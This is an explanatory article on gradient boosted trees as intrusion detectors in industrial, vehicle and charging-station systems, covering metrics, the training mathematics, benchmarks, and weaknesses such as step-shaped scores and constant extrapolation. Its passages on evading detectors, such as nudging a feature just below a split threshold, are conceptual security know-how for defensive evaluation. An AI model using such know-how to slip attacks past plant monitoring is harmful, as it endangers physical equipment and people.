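# Gradient boosted trees as intrusion detectors in cyber-physical systems: strengths, weaknesses and evasion

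## Intrusion detection in systems that control physical equipment

A cyber-physical system, such as a water plant, power grid or car, combines computers, networks and physical equipment to sense and control a process. An intrusion detection system is software that monitors the traffic or readings in such a system and raises an alarm when they look like an attack. Many of these detectors learn from recorded examples, and gradient boosted trees are among the most common models for tabular records. A gradient boosted model is a sum of small decision trees, each of which reduces the error left by the trees before it. These models often score very well on recorded attacks, but it is much less settled how well they detect attacks that nobody has recorded or attacks altered to evade them.

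These systems control physical equipment through repeating loops. In the loop described by NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses that value and a target, called the set point, to choose a command for an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some systems and every few minutes in others. Measurements and commands travel over a network, so someone who gets onto that network may be able to falsify a measurement or issue a command, and the equipment will often respond as if it were genuine.

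### Three systems and what a detector sees

The first example is a small laboratory gas pipeline that researchers built to produce data for security work. It has a pressure sensor, a pump, a solenoid valve, and a control system that uses the pump and valve to regulate the pressure (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022, *A False Sense of Security?*). The recorded data contain 274,628 network packets, about 22% of which belong to attacks. Some attacks inject false pressure readings, others send commands that switch a device's state, and others scan for devices or overload one with invalid messages. A detector receives the packets and the values inside them, such as the command type, set point, pump state and reported pressure.

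In a car, the electronic control units for systems such as the engine, brakes and steering share a network, very often a CAN (controller area network) bus. Each message carries an identifier and a short payload of data bytes. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026), which compares automotive detectors across datasets, groups them by the data they use. Flow-based detectors use the frequency, order and spacing of messages, payload-based detectors use the content, and hybrids use both. This choice limits which attacks a detector can find. A flood of extra messages disturbs the timing, while a forged speed value sent at the usual moment may show up only in the payload. The detectors in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), one of which uses the boosted-tree program XGBoost, classify each message separately, using its payload bytes.

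The third example is an electric-vehicle charging station, which connects to the power supply, a car and the operator's server. It exchanges messages with the car to set the charging current, switches the power on and off, meters the energy and reports to the server, which can also send it commands. A detector can use network flows, the station's electrical measurements and the activity of the station's processor. A network flow is a summary of one exchange between two machines, with details such as how long it lasted and how many packets and bytes went each way.

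A tree-based model needs a table. Each row stands for one message, one flow or one moment in time, each column is a feature, and a label marks whether the row belongs to an attack. Building the table can require estimating missing values. In *Decision Tree-based Detection of Denial of Service and Command Injection attacks*, Vuong, Loukas and colleagues built one for a small four-wheeled robot. Every row had eight features: incoming and outgoing network traffic, processor load, the rate of writing to disk, wheel speed, chassis vibration, power and current. One instrument measured vibration every 20 milliseconds, but six of the eight features had a new value only once a second. The instruments also ran on different clocks, so the researchers aligned the clocks and filled the gaps by interpolation. This produced 40,454 rows from about thirteen minutes of running, or roughly fifty rows a second.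 Most values for those six features are therefore estimates between two real measurements, and neighbouring rows can be nearly identical.

### Signatures, anomalies and labelled examples

A signature detector stores descriptions of known attacks, such as a specific sequence of packets, and raises an alarm when traffic matches one. This works well in offices, where the same malware turns up in many places, but less well in industrial plants. As Kus and colleagues point out, an attacker in a plant can send packets that also occur in legitimate traffic and time them to push the process into an unsafe state, so a signature has little to match.

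An anomaly detector models how the system usually runs and raises an alarm when something departs from that model, such as a control parameter outside its physical bounds. It can in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but detectors that learn from benign data alone have tended to find fewer attacks and raise more false alarms than those that also learn from attacks.

A supervised detector learns from examples labelled as attack or benign. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The detector might learn what normal operation looks like, or it might learn something closer to a set of signatures for the attacks in its training data, and it is hard to tell which from the finished model. On the gas pipeline data, Kus and colleagues found that three such detectors behaved much more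 like signature matchers.

Supervised training also needs labelled attacks, which are scarce. Operators have good reason not to let anyone attack a running plant to collect data, plants are hard to instrument during an attack, and the records are usually proprietary. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 83 datasets that researchers use for industrial systems and related fields. Only 15.7% came from real operations, while 39.8% came from physical testbeds and the rest from emulation, simulation or some mixture. Even the 15.7% overstates the supply of real attack data, because the purely operational datasets in the industrial groups, such as energy-management logs and heating and ventilation traces, have no recorded attack tactics.

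The datasets cover attacks unevenly. In the same catalogue, 85.5% of the datasets include the disruption of industrial control, but only 8.4% follow an intrusion across its stages, from early access to physical effect. Many datasets also label one broad time window as "attack", although the physical process may have begun to drift before the window opens and may still be unstable after it closes. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh (2026), in *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research*, likewise count the shortage of labelled attack data among the main obstacles to using machine learning in industrial plants. They add that general network datasets, some of them from the late 1990s, are still widely used as baselines.

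### Measuring a detector

The model scores each row, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Comparing alarms with labels gives four counts: true positives (attacks that raised an alarm), false negatives (attacks that did not), false positives (benign rows that raised an alarm) and true negatives (benign rows that did not). The usual measures combine these counts, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, gives the standard formulas for the first three below.

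- Detection rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attack samples that raise an alarm.
- False-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign samples that raise an alarm.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single number that is high only when precision and recall are both high.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the alarm threshold moves through all its values. An area of 1 means that every attack scores higher than every benign sample, and 0.5 is what random guessing gives.

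Precision depends on how common attacks are, and this catches people out. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 messages a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% produces the following:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, so precision is about 1% and F1 is about 0.02. Operators get about seven false alarms a minute. Yet the detector's accuracy, the share of all messages it classifies correctly, is 99%. Software that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

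Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued from it that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed attacks do. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce a later version of the calculation, with a million records a day and two intrusions of ten records each. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real.

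Test sets seldom have so few attacks. If the detector in the table ran on data where 22% of the packets were attacks, as in the gas pipeline recordings, its precision would be about 97% without any change to the detector. Precision and F1 from a test set are therefore a poor guide to performance in daily operation unless the mix of traffic is similar.

AUROC, by contrast, does not depend on how common attacks are, because it is calculated from the true-positive and false-positive rates. It therefore does not reveal a high share of false alarms either. Any detector that reaches the operating point in the table has an AUROC of at least 0.98. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a review of common mistakes in the field, gives an example with one attack for every hundred benign samples. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the detector raises 100 false alarms for every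 99 true ones. The review recommends reporting precision alongside recall and examining the ROC curve only up to a tolerable false-positive rate.

The robot experiment shows that a detector can improve on some measures while getting worse on another. With only the four network and computer features, Vuong and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 25.91% and missed 3.45% of attack samples. Adding the four physical features cut the false-positive rate to 4.56% and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.97, but the detector then missed 8.76% of attack samples. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does. At fifty rows a second, a 4.56% false-positive rate still produces more than two false alarms every second, unless a further step groups the rows into events.

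None of these measures accounts for time. A detector that raises its first alarm late in an attack can have the same detection rate as one that responds at once, if both flag a similar number of rows. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend also reporting the delay before detection and the number of false alarms per unit of time, but found that researchers rarely do.

### What differs from an office network

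Control traffic mostly repeats itself, unlike office traffic, which depends on what people are doing. Controllers read the same sensors at fixed intervals, and the readings have to be consistent with the physical process. This regularity helps the defender because even a slight manipulation, such as a small change to the acidity in a water treatment plant, may break a pattern. The advantage is probably smaller for road vehicles. Vuong and colleagues argue that remote-controlled vehicles in uncertain surroundings are less predictable than industrial plants, and a car with a human driver seems closer to those vehicles than to a plant.

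According to NIST, office systems can usually tolerate some delay, but many control systems cannot. A detector that only monitors the system need not slow the control loop, but its alarm is of little use if it arrives after an attacker has opened a valve. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026), a study of detectors for in-vehicle networks, mentions an earlier system that was 99.9% accurate but processed each message too slowly for real-time use.

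Control hardware also stays in use longer than office hardware, often 10 to 15 years or more compared with three to five. Many older devices have no encryption, password protection or error logging, and too little memory to add them. Software updates need thorough testing, and installing one may require an outage that the operator has to plan days or weeks ahead. A network detector is attractive partly because an operator can add it without changing these devices, but the model must be small if it has to run on similar hardware.

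Detection errors in these systems can cause physical damage. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tank of sulphuric acid, which may overflow before anyone notices if an attacker alters the flow readings and the detector misses it. False alarms can also cause damage if someone halts a continuous process because of one. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." This is a reason to send alarms to an operator before letting software cut off a device by itself.

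### Evasion, poisoning and new attacks

Evasion means altering an attack's input at run time so that a trained detector classifies it as benign, without changing the detector itself. On a pipeline, for example, an attacker who wants to report a false pressure might search for values that cause the intended damage but still score below the alarm threshold.

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker corrupts the training data, perhaps by adding attack traffic labelled as benign to the recordings, so the model is already wrong when training ends. NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks on machine learning, placing poisoning in the training stage and evasion in deployment.

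A new kind of attack resembles nothing in the training examples. The attacker has not tampered with the detector or its data, and may not even know that a detector exists. Leaving one family of attacks out of the training data tests whether a detector catches something new, but not what happens when an attacker adjusts a familiar attack until the alarm stops. Broader training data may help with new attacks, and control over where the data come from helps against poisoning, but neither prevents a determined attacker from evading the finished model.

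Evidence of evasion outside the laboratory comes mostly from other fields. The prominent cases that NIST discusses concern face recognition, phishing pages and malware. In the phishing case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

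Studies of evasion describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal here is to carry out a real attack without raising an alarm. Knowledge ranges from the white-box case, in which the attacker has the model and its training data, to the black-box case, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, with grey-box cases in between. Capability covers what the attacker can do, including which features are controllable, meaning the attacker can influence their values. For example, someone who forges a pressure reading chooses the number in the packet but may have no control over the pump's power consumption.

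## How gradient boosted trees reach a decision

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of tests. Each test compares one feature with a fixed number, called the split threshold, and sends the input down one of two branches. The input ends at a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path to a leaf.

Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, write a tree with J leaves as

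h(x) = b₁ · 1(x in R₁) + b₂ · 1(x in R₂) + … + b_J · 1(x in R_J)

Each R is the region of inputs that lead to one leaf, and each b is the value in that leaf. 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The regions never overlap, so only one term applies to any input. The regions are rectangles when there are two features and boxes when there are more.

One tree is rarely accurate enough. A small tree is coarse, since four leaves allow only four outputs, while a large tree is unstable because slightly different training data can produce quite different splits. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman (2001) described how to reduce both problems by adding up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.

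### Adding trees one at a time

Ideally, training would choose all the trees together, but there are far too many combinations to search. Friedman's method leaves the existing trees alone and adds one more:

1. Give every training row the same starting score.
2. For each row, calculate the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as that row's score rises.
3. Fit a small tree to the negatives of these slopes, so that adding the tree lowers the loss.
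4. Give each leaf the value that lowers the loss most for the rows in it.
5. Add the tree to the sum, usually scaled down, and return to step 2.

The slope is the "gradient" in gradient boosting. For a detector the usual loss is log loss, which starts by turning the score F into a probability of attack:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−F)

A score of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. The loss is −ln p for an attack and −ln(1 − p) for a benign row. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, where the label y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign row. The slope is −0.99 for an attack given a probability of 0.01 and −0.01 for one given 0.99, so the next tree depends mostly on the rows that the current model gets badly wrong.

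That helps when those rows are real attacks that the earlier trees missed, but it can hurt when the labels are wrong. If a dataset labels a broad time window as "attack", a row in that window with ordinary readings may keep a slope near −1 round after round, and the later trees may end up fitting the labelling error.

The scaling factor in step 5 is a number between 0 and 1 called the learning rate. In one of Friedman's simulations, with 5,000 training rows, a model with a learning rate of 1 did best after 15 trees, when its error was 0.48 times that of the best constant prediction. With a learning rate of 0.125, the best model needed 146 trees, but its relative error was 0.32. Even lower learning rates needed more trees and didn't reduce the error further. Friedman did not know why lowering the learning rate helped so much.

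Adding trees will eventually make the model fit noise in the training data. A common remedy is to stop adding them when performance on held-out data no longer improves. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-disk records, holds out the latest part of its training data for this purpose, then retrains on all the training data with the same number of trees. Holding out the latest data also makes sense for a plant or vehicle, because a detector always has to work on traffic from after its training period.

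### XGBoost's objective

XGBoost follows the same plan but adds an explicit penalty for complicated trees. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, define the quantity to minimise as

L = Σᵢ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + Σₖ Ω(fₖ), with Ω(f) = γT + ½λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum is the training loss over all rows, where ŷᵢ is the model's score for row i. The second sum adds a penalty for each tree fₖ. T is the number of leaves in the tree and wⱼ is the value in leaf j. Each extra leaf adds γ to the penalty, and λ sets how heavily large leaf values are penalized.

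When XGBoost adds a tree, it replaces the loss near each row's current score with a parabola. The parabola needs the slope g and also the curvature h, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. For log loss these are

g = p − y and h = p(1 − p)

Leaving out everything that the new tree f cannot change, the objective becomes

Σᵢ ( gᵢ f(xᵢ) + ½ hᵢ f(xᵢ)² ) + Ω(f)

All the rows in a leaf receive the same value w. Let G be the sum of their slopes and H the sum of their curvatures. The leaf then contributes

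G w + ½ (H + λ) w² + γ

This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point is at

w = −G / (H + λ)

Putting that value back in gives a contribution of −½ G² / (H + λ) + γ. The same expression shows whether a split is worthwhile. If a split divides a leaf into a left part L and a right part R, the objective falls by

Gain = ½ ( G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ) ) − γ

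XGBoost's basic algorithm sorts the rows by each feature in turn, calculates the gain at every possible threshold and chooses the split with the highest gain. It then repeats the search inside the two new leaves. The search is greedy, because it takes the best split available without checking whether a worse one would allow better splits later. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* warns that this occasionally produces a useless model, because the search considers only one feature at a time.

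### A leaf with four rows

Suppose three attacks and one benign row arrive at the same leaf, and each has a starting probability of 0.5. Every attack has a slope of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the benign row has a slope of 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. Every row has a curvature of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With λ = 1,

G = 3 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = −1

H = 4 × 0.25 = 1

w = −(−1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Adding 0.5 to the score raises the predicted probability of an attack for these rows from 0.5 to about 0.62, still below the leaf's actual attack share of 0.75. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the leaf value would be 1.0 and the probability about 0.73. With the penalty and a learning rate of 0.1, the tree would add only 0.05 to the score.

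If the next tree grouped the same four rows again, G would be about −0.51, H about 0.94 and the new leaf value about 0.26. The total score would be 0.76 and the probability about 0.68. Further rounds would keep moving the probability towards 0.75, where G reaches zero, so λ limits the size of each step much more than the final score. Ki and Guntuboyina (2026) similarly note in *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* that one tree with a leaf value of 1 has a squared penalty of 1, but K identical trees with leaf values of 1/K give the same total score for a penalty of only 1/K. Their theory of XGBoost therefore penalises absolute leaf values, which XGBoost also offers as an option.

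Now suppose the benign row has a rate of 44 messages per second and the attacks have rates of 56, 61 and 70. The three possible splits have these gains before subtracting γ:

| Split between | Left side | Right side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 44 and 56 | 1 benign | 3 attacks | 0.49 |
| 56 and 61 | 1 benign, 1 attack | 2 attacks | 0.08 |
| 61 and 70 | 1 benign, 2 attacks | 1 attack | −0.08 |

The first split has the largest gain, so the algorithm chooses it. If γ were 0.1, it would be the only split worth making. Every threshold above 44 and up to 56 gives the same gain because it divides the four rows in the same way. No row falls between 44 and 56 messages per second, so the software places the threshold by some convention, such as using the midpoint, 50. The classification of an input in that gap therefore depends partly on the convention.

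### A detector with three trees

The small imaginary detector below uses two features: message rate (in messages per second) and the size of the pressure change between readings (in bar). Its starting score is 0, and its leaf values are round numbers that already include the learning rate.

- Tree 1: a rate below 50 gives −0.8, and a rate of 50 or more gives +1.0.
- Tree 2: a pressure change below 0.4 gives −0.6, and a change of 0.4 or more gives +0.9.
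- Tree 3: a rate below 45 gives −0.3. At 45 or more, a pressure change below 0.2 gives −0.2 and a change of 0.2 or more gives +0.5.

The detector raises an alarm when the sum is at least 0. Two thresholds for the rate (45 and 50) and two for the pressure change (0.2 and 0.4) divide the possible inputs into nine cells.

| Message rate | Pressure change | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score | Probability | Alarm |
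|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Below 45 | Below 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.7 | 0.15 | No |
| Below 45 | 0.2 to below 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.7 | 0.15 | No |
| Below 45 | 0.4 or more | −0.8 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.45 | No |
| 45 to below 50 | Below 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.17 | No |
| 45 to below 50 | 0.2 to below 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.9 | 0.29 | No |
| 45 to below 50 | 0.4 or more | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0.65 | Yes |
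| 50 or more | Below 0.2 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 50 or more | 0.2 to below 0.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 50 or more | 0.4 or more | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +2.4 | 0.92 | Yes |

An attack sample with a rate of 60 and a pressure change of 0.5, written (60, 0.5), falls in the last cell. The trees' outputs there add up to 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.92.

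The table also shows some weaknesses. Any rate of 50 or more raises an alarm, even when the pressure is steady, so a harmless burst of messages would cause a false alarm. A large pressure change at a slow rate scores −0.2, just below the alarm threshold of 0. An operator could lower the threshold to catch it, but there are only eight different scores, so lowering it to −0.1 would have no effect. At −0.2, every input in that cell would raise an alarm at once.

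Tree 3 is the only tree that uses both features. Trees 1 and 2 give a pressure change the same weight at any message rate, but in Tree 3 the weight depends on the rate. Raising the pressure change from 0.1 to 0.3 in Tree 3 adds nothing below 45 messages per second and adds 0.7 above that. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a tree of depth d can combine at most d features. How much depth helps varies with the data. When Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry, the relative error was 0.57 with two-leaf trees and 0.43 with six-leaf trees. In a survey of shoppers' incomes, larger trees hardly helped.

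XGBoost can also handle missing sensor readings by giving each split a default branch. During training, it tries sending rows with missing values down each branch and keeps the one with the higher gain. If the pressure reading were missing, the example detector would raise an alarm at a rate of 60 whatever the default branches were, but at a rate of 47 its score could range from −1.6 to +0.6 depending on those branches.

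The probability of 0.92 assumes the same mix of traffic as in training. If attacks fell from 22% of the rows in training to 100 in a million in daily use, a score of 2.4 would mean a probability of about 0.4%, even if the probabilities were exactly right for the training mix. Too many trees can also distort the probabilities without making the classifications less accurate. In Friedman's simulation with full-sized steps, the probabilities were best after 20 trees, but the share of wrong classifications was lowest after 436.

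Working detectors are much larger than this one but use the same arithmetic. XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, and according to Ki and Guntuboyina, users typically allow several hundred to a few thousand trees. *Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning* (2026) describes a model with 800 trees of depth 3 that predicts the masses of subatomic particles. Those trees can contain up to 5,600 splits, but any one input passes through at most 2,400 of them.

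### A surface made of flat steps

The example detector's score is constant within each cell of the two-feature plane and can jump at the boundaries between cells. Inputs of (60, 0.5) and (51, 0.41) both score exactly 2.4, but at a pressure change of 0.1, reducing the rate from 50 to 49.9 drops the score from +0.2 to −1.6 and stops the alarm. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) treats these sharp jumps as a reason why tree ensembles are not robust everywhere. How far a particular sample has to move before its alarm stops depends on the surrounding cells.

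Sharp jumps are sometimes correct. A relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure behaves differently above and below that pressure, and a smooth model would blur the change. Where the true relationship is smooth, many trees with different thresholds can approximate it with small steps. Ki and Guntuboyina showed that XGBoost's objective for predicting numbers has an equivalent version over a broader class of functions, which includes many continuous ones. This partly explains how a model made of steps can do well on smooth data, although they did not prove that XGBoost's greedy training finds the best solution.

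More thresholds also mean more cells. If a model used 100 different thresholds for each of the four-wheeled robot's eight features, it would divide the possible inputs into about 10¹⁶ cells, nearly all of which would contain no training rows. The model still gives each empty cell a score by adding leaf values learned from rows in other cells. These scores are often reasonable, but there are no training examples in those cells to check them against.

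The score is constant within a cell, so its slope with respect to the features is zero there. At (60, 0.5), raising or lowering the rate by 1 leaves the score at 2.4, so a small test change does not show which direction would reduce it. At a threshold the score jumps and has no slope. Boosting uses a different slope, that of the loss with respect to the score, which is rarely zero. Trees can therefore learn from gradients during training, but evasion methods that need a gradient with respect to the features fail against them.

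Outside the range of the training data, the model's output stays at the value it learned at the edge. The example detector gives (600, 5) the same 2.4 as (60, 0.5). *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that this happens because every value beyond a feature's training range falls into the outermost cell.

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, measured how large this error can be in forecasting. They trained boosted trees on the monthly transactions of individual buyers in a service marketplace, then used them to forecast the total for all buyers. The total was about eight times the largest value for any single buyer, and the forecasts were 30 to 50 times too low. A single tree fitted directly to such values cannot predict more than the largest training value, because each leaf predicts an average of training values. A sum of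 boosted trees has no exact limit, but in 48 fitted models the forecast of the total never exceeded 95% of the largest training value. Using LightGBM's option to fit linear functions in the leaves instead of constants reduced the failure but did not eliminate it.

A tree model's score stays constant beyond the range of its training data. This may do no harm when a known attack becomes more extreme, because a detector does not need to forecast a total. A flood of 600 messages per second still raises an alarm. But the constant score causes trouble when the training examples at the edge of the range are benign. If every attack in training involved extra messages, a device that has gone silent would fall in the same cell as slow, normal traffic. With a rate of 0 and no change in the last pressure reading, the example detector gives a score of −1.7.

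The score does not show that such an input is unusual, so an operator needs a separate check. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a row is from the training average while accounting for the spread of the features and the correlations between them. It then calculates the share of new rows farther from the average than 95% of the training rows. A similar check could warn an operator that a detector is receiving inputs unlike its training data, although an unusual row is not necessarily an attack.

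### How a random forest differs

A random forest is also a collection of decision trees, but each tree is trained on its own random sample of the rows. No tree depends on the errors of another, so they can all be trained at the same time. The forest then averages their outputs.

In a random forest that estimates probabilities, the leaf with three attacks and one benign row would hold 0.75, the share of attacks, and each tree would be a rough detector by itself. In the boosted model, that leaf held +0.5, a correction to the starting score. A later boosted tree may have small values that make little sense without the trees before it. Adding trees to a forest mainly steadies the average, while adding them in boosting keeps reducing the training loss and can eventually cause overfitting.

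Once trained, gradient boosted trees and random forests are almost the same kind of object. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) defines both as a sum of tree outputs, which a random forest then divides by the number of trees. A random forest with ordinary leaves therefore also has flat cells with zero slope, jumps between them, and constant values beyond the training range. XGBoost also borrows from random forests the option of limiting each tree to a random selection of features. Chen and Guestrin report that users found this even better at preventing overfitting than sampling rows.

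### LightGBM and CatBoost

LightGBM and CatBoost also produce sums of trees, normally with constant leaves. They differ from XGBoost mainly in how they grow the trees and how they handle categorical features, such as message identifiers.

LightGBM grows a tree by splitting whichever leaf reduces the loss most, at any depth, while XGBoost by default completes one level before starting the next. LightGBM's approach tends to give a lower training loss for the same number of leaves, but its *Features* page warns that it may overfit small datasets. LightGBM also saves time by grouping feature values into bins and testing thresholds only between bins. XGBoost can now do the same, as *Benchmarking state-of-the-art gradient boosting algorithms for classification* (2023) notes. In *LightGBM*, Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017) further sped up training by skipping many of the rows with small slopes when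 searching for splits and by merging features that are rarely non-zero together. They reported training up to 20 times faster than conventional boosting with almost the same accuracy.

CatBoost grows symmetric trees, which use the same feature and threshold for every split at a given level. CatBoost could not produce the example detector's Tree 3 as it stands, because that tree tests the pressure change on only one side. Symmetric trees are quick to evaluate, and Prokhorenkova and colleagues consider them less likely to overfit.

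CatBoost's other main change is meant to limit leakage from the labels. A common way to turn a category into a number is to use the share of attacks among the training rows in that category. If an identifier occurs only once, that share is the row's own label, possibly blended with an overall average. The model can then classify the training data perfectly but learn nothing that works on new data. CatBoost puts the rows in a random order and calculates each row's number from earlier rows only. An optional mode applies the same principle to the slopes, because a training row's score otherwise depends on that row's label.

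CatBoost's developers compared it with XGBoost and LightGBM on nine datasets. The other two programs had a log loss between 0.04% and 17% higher than CatBoost, and the differences were statistically significant on six datasets. Applying the ordering to the slopes helped most on small datasets and made little difference on several others. These results are weak evidence about which program would make the best intrusion detector, because the developers were testing their own program, in 2017, on tasks such as predicting clicks and customer departures.

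## Why boosted trees are chosen as supervised detectors

Researchers who choose boosted trees for intrusion detection usually give some mix of five reasons: the models are accurate on tabular data, need little tuning, handle mixed scales and missing values, run fast without a graphics processor, and let an analyst see which features led to an alarm. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the accuracy claim has weakened most since 2022.

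### The case for accuracy in 2022

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) is an influential comparison of tree ensembles and neural networks on 45 datasets from many fields. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights. The study tested about 400 random combinations of settings for each model on each dataset, and most training sets had at most 10,000 rows. XGBoost and the other tree ensembles performed better on average, regardless of how many combinations were tried for the networks.

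The researchers then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed the training labels, so that similar rows had similar labels, the trees lost a lot of accuracy but the networks lost hardly any. This suggests that the trees had learned abrupt changes in the original data that the networks had missed. Adding random features hurt simple networks more than trees, and removing unimportant features narrowed the gap between networks and trees.

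When the last experiment rotated the data, replacing the original columns with mixtures of them, the networks outperformed the trees. A tree tests one column at a time, which works well when each column represents a distinct quantity, such as pressure or message rate, but badly when the useful information is spread over many columns.

These results don't carry over directly to intrusion detection. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out time series and data streams, deleted rows with missing values and gave both classes equal numbers of rows. Security data often arrives as a time series or stream, with missing values and imbalanced classes. They also dropped any dataset on which a simple linear model did nearly as well as the more complex ones, a sensible check that detection studies could copy.

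### Neural networks catch up

By 2025 the trees had lost most of their lead. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053. CatBoost came first with ordinary tuning. When they combined the predictions of several differently tuned versions of the same model (ensembling), the top three were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM and RealMLP (another neural network).

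The same benchmark included TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Its developers train this neural network once, on a very large number of synthetic tables. A user then gives it labelled rows and new rows, and it predicts the new labels without further training. TabPFN won by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for its 2025 version, which had up to 10,000 training rows.

*Beyond IID* (2026) extended the comparison to 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. Some of its tests use rows from a later period than the training data, or from groups, such as hospitals, that the training data doesn't include. It ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The rating of XGBoost with default settings is set at 1000.

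| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RealMLP | 1056 | 1202 | 1283 | 1.68 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 | – | – | 2.39 |
| TabM | 1111 | 1169 | 1212 | 0.97 |
| CatBoost | 1139 | 1189 | 1208 | 0.20 |
| TabICLv2 (a foundation model) | 1205 | – | – | 2.42 |
| LightGBM | 991 | 1149 | 1188 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 1000 | 1112 | 1138 | 1.68 |
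| Random forest | 875 | 945 | 962 | 0.41 |

The times are for tuned models without ensembling, except for the two foundation models, where they are for the default version. With both models at their best, RealMLP would beat CatBoost in about 61% of comparisons. CatBoost, TabM and the two foundation models are too close to rank with confidence.

The foundation models did best on small datasets. Above 100,000 training rows, the best of them fell about eight places in a ranking of 28 entries, after adjusting for other properties of the data. Recorded security datasets are often larger than that. Examples are the gas pipeline dataset and the industrial part of the smart-city data in *Optimizing IoT Intrusion Detection with Tabular Foundation Models for Smart City Forensics* (2026), which has 287,194 records. But an operator with few labelled attacks may have a small dataset, and *A Comparative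 Study of Large Language Models for Industrial Cyber-Physical Security* gives this shortage as a reason for trying foundation models on industrial data.

RealMLP ranked first on large datasets and on those that tested predictions for a later period, which a working detector has to make. CatBoost ranked first on datasets with a categorical column of more than 50 categories, which could include message identifiers on a vehicle network. RealMLP also ranked first on datasets that tested predictions for groups absent from training, a test comparable to moving a detector to another plant. But there were only 18 such datasets, and about 95% of the differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant.

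The evidence on large datasets is mixed. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), its latest model at the time beat boosted trees that had eight hours of tuning, on datasets with up to a million rows and 200 features. *Beyond IID* tested the same model on 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows and found that it fell far behind. Several of the researchers behind that benchmark also develop TabPFN, so this result runs against their interest. One of them helped create RealMLP, so its first place calls for a little more caution. *The Current Generation of Tabular Foundation Models*, a critical review, concludes that independent evidence does not yet match the benchmark claims. The models are also changing quickly, and *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) already uses TabPFN 3.5.

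Accuracy on general tabular data is therefore still a good reason to include boosted trees in a comparison, but no longer a strong reason to prefer them to a well-tuned neural network.

### A microgrid and a drone network

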